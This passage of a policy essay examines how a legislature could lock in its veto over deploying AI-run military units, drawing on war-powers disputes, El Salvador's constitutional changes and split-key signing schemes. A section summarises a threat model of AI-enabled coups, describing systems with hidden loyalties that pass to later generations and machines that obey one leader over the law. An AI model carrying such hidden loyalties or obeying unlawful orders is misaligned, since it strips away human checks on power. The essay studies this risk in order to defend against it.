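The same problem arose in the litigation over Trump's emergency tariffs. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In 1985, after *Chadha*, Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used a 1977 law on emergency economic powers to tax imports from most of the world.

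When the Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025, Justice Gorsuch said that Congress could not, as a practical matter, get such a power back once it had given it away, and called this a "one-way ratchet". The Solicitor General, D. John Sauer, answered that Congress had passed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency in 2023. But President Biden signed that resolution, so the example shows only that Congress can recover a power the president is willing to give up.

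In February 2026 the court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v Trump* that the 1977 law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts observed that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that judges should hesitate to read an ambiguous statute as giving away a power that Congress would find so hard to get back.

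This approach would help against a president who claimed that the vague words of an old law permitted autonomous weapons, but not if Congress openly repealed the approval rule. Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought that courts should not demand unusually clear words in foreign affairs, and more judges might agree with him in a case about weapons than in one about tariffs.

Congress can also obstruct its own procedures. The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines that let members force a vote on ending an emergency. In March 2025 the House majority voted not to count the remaining days of that year's session as calendar days for resolutions against the first tariff emergency, so the deadline could not arrive. The House could suspend Gillibrand's fast procedure just as easily, but the ban would stay in place because no weapon would gain approval. A fast procedure for withdrawing permission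 would be much less reliable, since the president's supporters could suspend it and the weapons would stay in use.

Recovery also becomes harder in practice as time passes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that limits are easier to impose before weapons are fielded, because weapons programmes gain political supporters and the armed forces come to depend on the systems they use. Gillibrand's three-year expiry reduces this problem for weapons that Congress has approved, since either house could refuse to renew the permission. The expiry would not help if Congress had repealed the whole Act.

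### When bombing is not "hostilities"

A president might not need Congress to repeal a law if he can argue that it does not cover his actions. American aircraft and missiles began striking Libya on 19 March 2011, to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. President Obama reported the operation to Congress two days later, so the 60 days allowed by the War Powers Resolution ended on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command and the United States mainly supplied refuelling and intelligence, but American aircraft and armed drones were still hitting targets. Obama continued the operation without authorisation from Congress.

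The administration argued that the deadline did not apply because the operation no longer amounted to "hostilities", a word that the War Powers Resolution does not define. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before a Senate committee in June. He relied on the combination of a limited mission, little risk of casualties among American forces, a low likelihood of escalation, and limited military means. He also cited a 1975 letter in which government lawyers had associated hostilities with units exchanging fire.

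The argument had some basis, since Congress had left the word undefined and earlier administrations had read it narrowly. But it is hard to reconcile with the word's ordinary meaning or with the law's purpose of making Congress share the decision to go to war. The Libyans under missile attack were certainly in hostilities. The New York Times reported that senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had disagreed with Koh, and that Obama had overruled them.

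On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against restricting money for it. Ten representatives sued the president. A federal judge dismissed the case in October because the members had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of personal injury needed to sue. The operation ended that month.

In 2025 the Trump administration used similar reasoning for its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. It told Congress that the 60-day limit did not apply, because drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes and the boats' crews could not endanger American personnel. Under that test, a government needs to ask Congress less often as it relies more on machines, and a force made up entirely of autonomous weapons could fight for years without exposing any American soldiers to enemy fire.

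Posner and Vermeule discuss a related form of evasion. If a law forbids bicycles in the park, a later legislature could declare that two-wheeled vehicles made after 1900 are "shmicycles" and so not covered. They think the problem is manageable because courts often decide whether someone has evaded a law by renaming what it forbids. In Libya, however, the executive did the redefining without any vote, and no court considered whether it was right.

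Gillibrand's bill avoids the most obvious gap in the War Powers Resolution. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, so the ban applies whether or not soldiers are at risk or anyone calls the fighting hostilities. The bill is weaker in its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator might select three trucks he can see on a screen, or he might select every military vehicle in a province for the next month and let the machine find them. The second case looks like an autonomous weapon with a broad instruction, but the secretary decides which exemption to claim. Members of Congress who disagreed would probably have no more standing to sue than the ten who sued over Libya.

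## Protecting a legislature's veto over AI-run forces

In the earlier example, a 100-member legislature must consent before anyone deploys an AI-run unit. A government with 55 seats wants to end that veto, and it could try any of seven methods found in the cases so far.

| Attack | Where it happened | What became of the protection | What the veto would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeal | Queensland, 1921–22; New South Wales, 1930 | Queensland's upper house had no lock and voted for its own abolition. A referendum rule saved the one in New South Wales because a court enforced it. | A place in the constitution |
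| Changing the lock first | New South Wales, 1857; El Salvador, 2024–25 | Majorities removed or loosened the special procedure, then used the easier one. | A lock that covers itself, and an election before any change to it |
| Changing who votes | Germany, 1933; South Africa, 1955 | Both governments reached two-thirds, one after arresting opponents and the other by enlarging the Senate. | A threshold based on all members, with new seats left out of the count until an election |
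| Removing the court | South Africa, 1952; El Salvador, 2021; Pakistan, 2025 | The attempt failed in South Africa, where the old court could still hear the case. It worked in the other two. | Constitutional rules on who sits in the court and what it hears |
| Setting the rule aside by a special Act | Britain, 2019 | A short Act fixed the election that a two-thirds rule had blocked three times. | A ban on authorising deployments by ordinary Act |
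| Delegating the power | Germany, 1933 | The delegation had an end date, but the cabinet chose who could sit in the parliament that renewed it. | Permission only for a named force, place and period |
| Defining the force out of the rule | United States, 1904, 2011 and 2025 | Executive lawyers put weapons, bombing and drone strikes outside the rules, and Congress did not stop them. | A definition based on what a system can do |

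The government would choose the easiest route, so a drafter who closes one and leaves the others open gains little. Defining the force as outside the rule is easiest, because it takes only a legal opinion. A special Act or a broad delegation takes 51 votes and leaves the veto formally in place, so voters may not notice that it has stopped working. South Africa's method also began with a bare majority, but it took the government years and a great deal of money.

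A statute's requirement of a two-thirds vote for repeal has stopped a simple majority from repealing it only where a higher law backed the requirement. In a country whose constitution outranks its statutes, the legislature's veto over AI-run forces therefore belongs in the constitution.

To guard against these attacks on courts, a constitution could also require that any dispute about the veto be decided by the judges who held office when the government introduced its bill. This would prevent a new or packed court from deciding the dispute, but it would not stop a majority that dismisses the judges and ignores the rules for doing so.

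The definition of AI-run forces has to cover more than the armed forces, since an intelligence agency, a police force or a contractor could own the same machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that a machine's capabilities matter more than its intended function, so a group of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a fighting force needs similar safeguards. But such a rule might cover delivery robots, which a legislature can't realistically vote on.

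### El Salvador changes its lock

El Salvador's 1983 constitution barred presidents from succeeding themselves. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions to that effect. One stripped the rights of citizenship from anyone who promoted re-election, and another made insurrection a duty if a president broke the rule. Article 248 required one legislature to approve a constitutional amendment by a simple majority and the next to ratify it by two-thirds. It also forbade any amendment to the rules on alternation in the presidency, so it combined a manner-and-form rule with an eternity clause.

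On 1 May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's supporters in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly dismissed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed replacements the same day, without following the selection procedure in the constitution. In September the new judges held that the ban on re-election applied to the previous president but not to the sitting one. Bukele stood again in 2024 and won.

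On 29 April 2024 the assembly voted to let a single legislature both approve and ratify an amendment, provided that three-quarters of its members voted to ratify. One deputy described this as "adding one more lock" and said that it took nothing away from Article 248, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency* (2024). The new threshold is higher than the old route's two-thirds, but because the old route stayed open, adding a second one could not make the constitution harder to amend.

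Under the old rule, a general election fell between the two votes, so voters could take a proposal into account when they chose the legislature that would ratify it. International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024) notes that the outgoing assembly approved the change to this rule nearly three months after the election of 4 February. The new assembly ratified it in January 2025 by 57 votes to 3, as El Salvador Now's *El Salvador Congress ratifies reform for fast track changes to Constitution* (2025) reports. The change to Article 248 thus followed the procedure in Article 248, but voters had no chance to consider it when they elected the assembly that ratified it. Amnesty International's *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* (2025) warned that the change would drastically reduce the space for public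 debate on fundamental decisions.

On 31 July 2025 the assembly approved and ratified a set of amendments in three hours and forty-seven minutes, again by 57 votes to 3. They let a president stand for re-election without limit, lengthened the term from five years to six and abolished the second round of voting. To finish in one night, the ruling party relied on certificates from the official gazette (El Salvador Now, *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments*, 2025). International IDEA (2025) reports that there was no debate before ratification, and that a transitional clause shortened Bukele's current term so that the next presidential election would fall in 2027. His party confirmed him as its candidate in July 2026, according to ABC News' *El Salvador's ruling party clears the way for Bukele's 3rd term* (2026).

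A party that could count on 57 of 60 votes could easily meet a threshold of 40 or 45. Its obstacle was having to wait for the legislative election due in 2027, and the new Article 248 removed that wait. The new text kept the eternity clause, so Olmedo argues that the July amendments broke a limit that the same party had left in force when it made amendment faster. He sees no domestic remedy because the country no longer has an independent constitutional court.

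Bukele's party has also changed the election rules. In 2023 an ordinary law cut the assembly from 84 seats to 60 and changed the formula for allocating them. In 2024 the party won 54 of the 60 seats with about 70 per cent of the vote. In May 2026, according to ABC Color's *El Parlamento de El Salvador ratificará cuestionadas reformas en materia electoral* (2026), the assembly was about to ratify an amendment that would end the parties' right to propose three of the five judges on the electoral tribunal and let a committee of deputies select the candidates.

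A minimum interval before the election would repair the rule about two legislatures. Sweden's constitution also requires two votes with an election between them, but the proposal must normally reach parliament at least nine months before that election. Under the Swedish rule, El Salvador's assembly could not have ratified its April 2024 proposal until after the 2027 election. Any rule protecting the veto over AI-run forces should include the same interval.

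### How long eternity clauses last

Drafters increasingly try to make some constitutional rules unamendable. The Israeli scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2013 and found unamendable provisions in 212 of them. The share rose from 17 per cent of constitutions adopted before 1945 to about 54 per cent of those adopted after 1988. About four in five of the constitutions in force at the end of 2015 had either an unamendable provision or a weaker restriction, meaning a clause that makes some parts harder to amend than others or that limits amendment only for a time or during an emergency.

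Most unamendable provisions do not protect themselves from amendment, and Roznai (2014) concluded that in practice they can be amended. For example, Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a revolution, protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment. In 1989 parliament amended the list of protected principles and opened the way to privatisation.

An eternity clause also lasts no longer than the constitution that contains it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated the average life of a constitution at 19 years. France's ban on amending the republican form of government lasted longer, from 1884 until July 1940, when the two chambers met at Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain draw up a new constitution.

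Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* suggests that courts have seldom used these clauses to good effect. He studied 114 decisions by European courts between 1945 and 2016. Judges struck down an amendment under an entrenchment clause in 28 of them, but he thinks only about a third of those rulings protected the essentials of constitutional government. In his view, the rest mostly restricted democratic self-rule without good reason, and he concludes that the clauses are not an effective defence of democracy.

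Hein's conclusion is a little too strong for his evidence. His count leaves out amendments that governments never proposed because they expected to lose in court, and it depends on his own view of which principles are essential. Still, about nine useful rulings in seventy years is a small number.

The constitutional lawyer Richard Albert objects to eternity clauses because they deny citizens the right to redefine their own constitution. He would replace them with a device that keeps their symbolic force but leaves a lawful way to change the protected rule. His approach suits a veto over armed force, because a majority that has a slow but lawful way to end the veto has less reason to capture the court first.

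### Who else should agree

A parliamentary majority often gains from giving up the veto, because its own leaders command the forces. Repeal should therefore also require the consent of people who would gain nothing from it. Federal constitutions offer a model. ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments* explains that they involve the states or provinces in amendments, usually through a second chamber and sometimes also through the state parliaments, because the constitution is a pact that neither the federal nor the state level should change alone.

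A second chamber helps only if the government cannot fill it with its own supporters. Ministers packed the appointed council in Queensland and the enlarged Senate in South Africa. Germany's Bundesrat would be much harder to pack because its members belong to state governments, so a party has to win state elections to gain seats there.

States also have their own reason to care about the veto, because AI-run units could enter their territory. In 2025 California, Oregon and Illinois sued to stop the president from using National Guard troops in their cities. But state politicians belong to national parties, and a popular government's party may also control most of the states.

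Voters have the best record in the earlier cases, where they refused to abolish upper houses in two Australian states and to lengthen New Zealand's parliamentary term. They are less dependable when a leader is very popular or already controls the streets. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67.3 per cent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, although 57.9 per cent thought that criticising him or his government could bring them trouble. In December 1851, weeks after Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte had used troops to dissolve the French parliament, voters approved his action by more than seven million votes to fewer than 700,000. A referendum on the veto therefore has to take place while the units still need the legislature's permission to move.

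*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) shows that giving the right groups a stake in a policy can protect it better than raising the vote needed to repeal it. American courts will not enforce an unrepealable statute, but politicians get a similar result by creating groups that will defend a policy. Congress could legally repeal Social Security, the American public pension, but President Roosevelt designed it so that the people who relied on it would fight for it, and Congress has never repealed it. State governors who had a vote on every deployment in their own state would probably defend that vote in the same way. The same mechanism can also work against the veto, because the companies that build autonomous weapons, and the towns where they build them, would lobby to keep them in use.

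Some proposals place vetoes outside the state. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities and the communities most exposed to military AI formal power to stop the transfer or deployment of research. A university could use that power to refuse a contract, but its veto would have little effect on machines that an army already owns.

### Letting a minority sue

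If the government deploys units without consent, or repeals the veto unlawfully, someone must be able to sue. The majority won't, since its own leaders gave the order. American courts dismissed the suit that ten representatives brought over military action in Libya, and Congress probably cannot give its members the right to sue by statute. A 1996 law expressly let any member of Congress challenge the president's new power to cancel items of spending, but in *Raines v Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that the six members who sued had no standing.

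Other constitutions grant the right directly. In France, sixty members of either house can refer a bill to the Constitutional Council. The president cannot sign it until the Council rules, which it must do within a month, or within eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a statute. After the February 2025 election, a quarter was 158 members. The AfD, the largest opposition party, had 152, and the Greens and the Left Party together had 149, so neither the AfD nor the other two parties could bring a case on their own.

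The French arrangement is better for protecting the veto. The number of legislators needed to bring a challenge is low enough for a small opposition to reach, and the judges rule before a repeal takes effect, as they did in New South Wales. The same minority should be able to challenge a deployment, so it needs to know about deployments. Soldiers tell their families where they are going, but a government could move machines with very few people knowing. Forethought recommends telling legislators from all the major parties how the government uses AI in high-stakes settings such as the military, even when the information has to stay secret from the public.

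### When nobody can refuse an order

A court that rules against an unlawful repeal has no troops to enforce its decision. In New South Wales and South Africa, the ministers obeyed the judges. A minister who defied them would have needed officials, police officers and perhaps soldiers to cooperate, and some might have refused.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demand it, which gave the assembly a veto over this use of force. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members voted to end it and none voted against. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag members out of the building and that they had not done it. When the Constitutional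 Court removed him from office in April 2025, it attributed the assembly's quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines built to obey the president could have emptied the chamber before the vote.

Forethought's central argument is that advanced AI could remove a crucial check on power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and the reluctance of those people to follow illegal orders has limited what rulers can do. Advanced AI could replace them with systems that answer to one person. Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military systems obey him, and engineers in a hurry might train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. A company executive might build in a hidden loyalty that each generation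 of systems passes on to the next. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take over a regular army's machines. The army need not be fully automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could not intervene.

Forethought discusses systems much more capable than those of 2025, and it accepts that public scrutiny would push armies towards machines that respect the law. It illustrates its argument with invented scenarios and calls the risk alarmingly high, but does not put a number on it. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that armies would adopt such systems before solving the problem of command. Forethought argues that competition between states, or a war, could rush them, which seems plausible but is a forecast.

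Its main recommendations for military systems are these:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, and several independent groups should test whether it does.
- No single person should command enough autonomous weapons to seize power. Either different officers each control a small group, or several officials must approve the orders for a large one, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.
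- More than one company should supply the weapons, using AI from more than one developer, so that a hidden loyalty in one system cannot spread to all of them.
- Every autonomous weapon should have a remote off-switch under human control that does not depend on what a neural network has learned.

More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a human insurrection. This would help a legislature more than the other proposals, because its members meet inside the country.

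Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects contract terms and outside oversight to last longer, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. This is too hopeful about contracts, since a government can change suppliers, or pass a law overriding the terms with the same 55 votes that repeal the veto.

In a 2025 article, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the case for AI that follows the law. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents that will do anything their principal asks, and argue that agents acting for the state in particular should refuse to break the law. Such a system would protect the veto from a general who ignored it, but not from a lawful repeal, because the repeal would change the law the system follows.

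A disputed repeal is harder still. Suppose 55 members vote to repeal the veto when the constitution requires 67, and the defence minister then orders the units to deploy. Units that treated the official gazette as conclusive would have accepted El Salvador's amendments within hours. Units that followed the highest court would be deferring to whoever had appointed its judges. The safest instruction is to treat the veto as still in force until a court that existed before the dispute has ruled. This at least keeps the units where they are, but Forethought itself says it is unclear what AI should do when authorities disagree about the law.

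### Keys in separate hands

A lock in the hardware spares the machine from having to answer a legal question. Between 1959 and 1963 the British air force operated sixty American Thor nuclear missiles under such an arrangement. A British officer held the key that launched a missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead, so neither government could use the weapons alone. No legislature appears to hold such a key over any weapon today. For AI-run units it might work like this:

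1. Each unit accepts a deployment order only if the order carries two digital signatures, one from the military command and one from the legislature.
2. An officer of the legislature signs after a vote. The signature names the units, the area and an end date.
3. When the date passes, the units return to base and stop unless a new signature arrives.
4. If a majority repeals the veto, the officer's legal duties change but the units do not. The government still has to obtain the signature or rebuild the units without the lock.

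The third step closes the gap in the British and American expiry rules, which would not stop machines the army already owned. Under the fourth, repeal alone does not release the force.

A government could threaten or replace a single officer, so it would be safer to divide the legislature's key. Cryptographic methods dating from 1979 can split a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can use it and fewer cannot. Suppose the presiding officers of the two chambers, the leader of the opposition, the chief justice and a representative of the states each hold one of five shares, and any three can sign. A government would then have to win over three of them to release the force. Three refusals would block release, since blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders. Requiring four signatures would make release harder, but any two holders could then stop the force from defending the country.

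Keys would not settle whether a repeal was valid. A majority that had lawfully repealed the veto could order the holders to sign, and a holder who refused would be breaking the law unless the constitution protected the office. But the arrangement would restore what AI-run forces otherwise remove, a small number of people who, like the South Korean commanders, can refuse and whose refusal matters. It would also slow the government down and make its intentions plain.

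The engineering may be the weaker part. The army holds the machines, and its contractors write the software. A government trying to escape the lock could order new units without one, and Forethought warns that advanced AI could make it possible to build a force quickly and in secret, so inspectors who answer to the legislature would have to examine factories as well as finished weapons. The signing system would also become a target for foreign hackers.

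### The dead hand and the mast

Thomas Jefferson gave the classic objection to all such locks in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. He anticipated the reply that the living can repeal what they dislike, but wrote that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" because factions, bribery and the difficulty of assembling a majority hinder it.

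Jefferson's argument counts against a two-thirds clause and in favour of an expiry date on permission to use force. But a veto over deployment is an unusual target for it, because the veto leaves later members free to decide by simple majority each time whether to send the units. The two-thirds clause stops the present 55 members from taking that vote away from their successors. If the commander they released could never be brought back under control, their repeal would bind later generations far more tightly than the clause had.

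Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, offered the best-known defence of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will make him steer onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. The case for having legislators commit themselves before a crisis follows the same reasoning. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster took back much of the comparison with constitutions. He now thought that the people who write constitutions mostly bind others, including later majorities who did not ask to be bound.

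Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, raised a different objection to the comparison in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows that the song will damage his judgement, but a later majority that rejects an old rule may simply have reconsidered it. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on one religious view after long doubt, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. Later her doubts revive and she asks for the key. If the friend refuses, he is taking sides in her argument with herself, even if he calls this respect for her earlier decision.

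The criticism is strong when the entrenched rule decides a question on which people reasonably disagree, such as the limits of free speech. It is weaker against the veto, which leaves each decision on the use of force to an elected majority, as Waldron would want. But it still applies to the clause against repealing the veto, since a majority might honestly conclude that votes on deployment make the country less safe. One reply is that majority rule is fair partly because the losers can win next time, and that an army freed from the veto could end that. Waldron's answer to such arguments is that people also disagree in good faith about what democracy requires, and that something is lost whenever judges settle the matter for them.

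Locking in the veto does restrict later majorities, but the restriction is smallest if the lock only delays repeal until after an election. A majority that still wants to end the veto after explaining itself to voters has a far better claim to do so than one that votes to end it in the week it takes office.

### Delay in war

A ballistic missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, which is too little time for a parliament to debate. This is a good reason to let some defensive systems act without a vote, as the Gillibrand bill does, but it doesn't justify exempting an invasion, which takes weeks to prepare.

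The sixty days allowed by the American War Powers Resolution would not restrain machines that could finish a campaign sooner, so a limit on the size of the force would suit them better. The executive might have advance permission to use, say, fifty units for forty-eight hours against an attack on the country's territory, after which the permission would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. A government could still do serious harm with fifty units, so the number would need to be small enough that the rest of the country's forces could stop them.

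A legislature must also be able to meet during a war. Sweden has a War Delegation, made up of the Speaker and fifty other members, which can replace the full parliament if the country is at war. A body of that size could vote from a shelter, but it would be much easier to capture or intimidate than the full parliament of 349. It should therefore be able to renew permission but not to repeal the veto.

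Even with these measures, a country that requires votes will sometimes move more slowly than an enemy that does not, and its ministers will have to explain plans they would prefer to keep secret. Letting a minority of members sue could add to the delay, which is why the time limit on the French court matters. South Korea's assembly voted in the middle of the night with soldiers in the building, so the delay need not be long.

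### Locking in bad rules

A device that protects good rules can also be used to protect bad ones. In early 1861 Congress tried to keep the southern states in the Union by proposing an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power to interfere with slavery in the states. It passed the House by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, but the Civil War began before enough states could ratify it. If they had, opponents could have challenged the 1865 amendment abolishing slavery as unconstitutional.

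Judges can also stretch a protected principle. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court relied on the unamendable clause on secularism to strike down an amendment, supported by 411 of 550 members of parliament, that would have let women wear headscarves at universities. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* defends the idea of two levels of law-making but warns people who write and interpret constitutions to guard against abuse of the form.

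New Zealand's politicians dealt with this problem by reserving entrenchment for the basic rules of representative democracy. For armed force, a narrower test may be easier to apply, namely whether the entrenched rule leaves the decision to a majority of each later legislature. The veto over deployment passes this test. The Salvadoran and American rules fail because they settle a question permanently, and Pakistan's protection of its field marshal fails because it takes a decision away from the ordinary majority. Requiring a two-thirds vote for each deployment would also fail, since 34 members out of 100 could stop the other 66 from defending the country.
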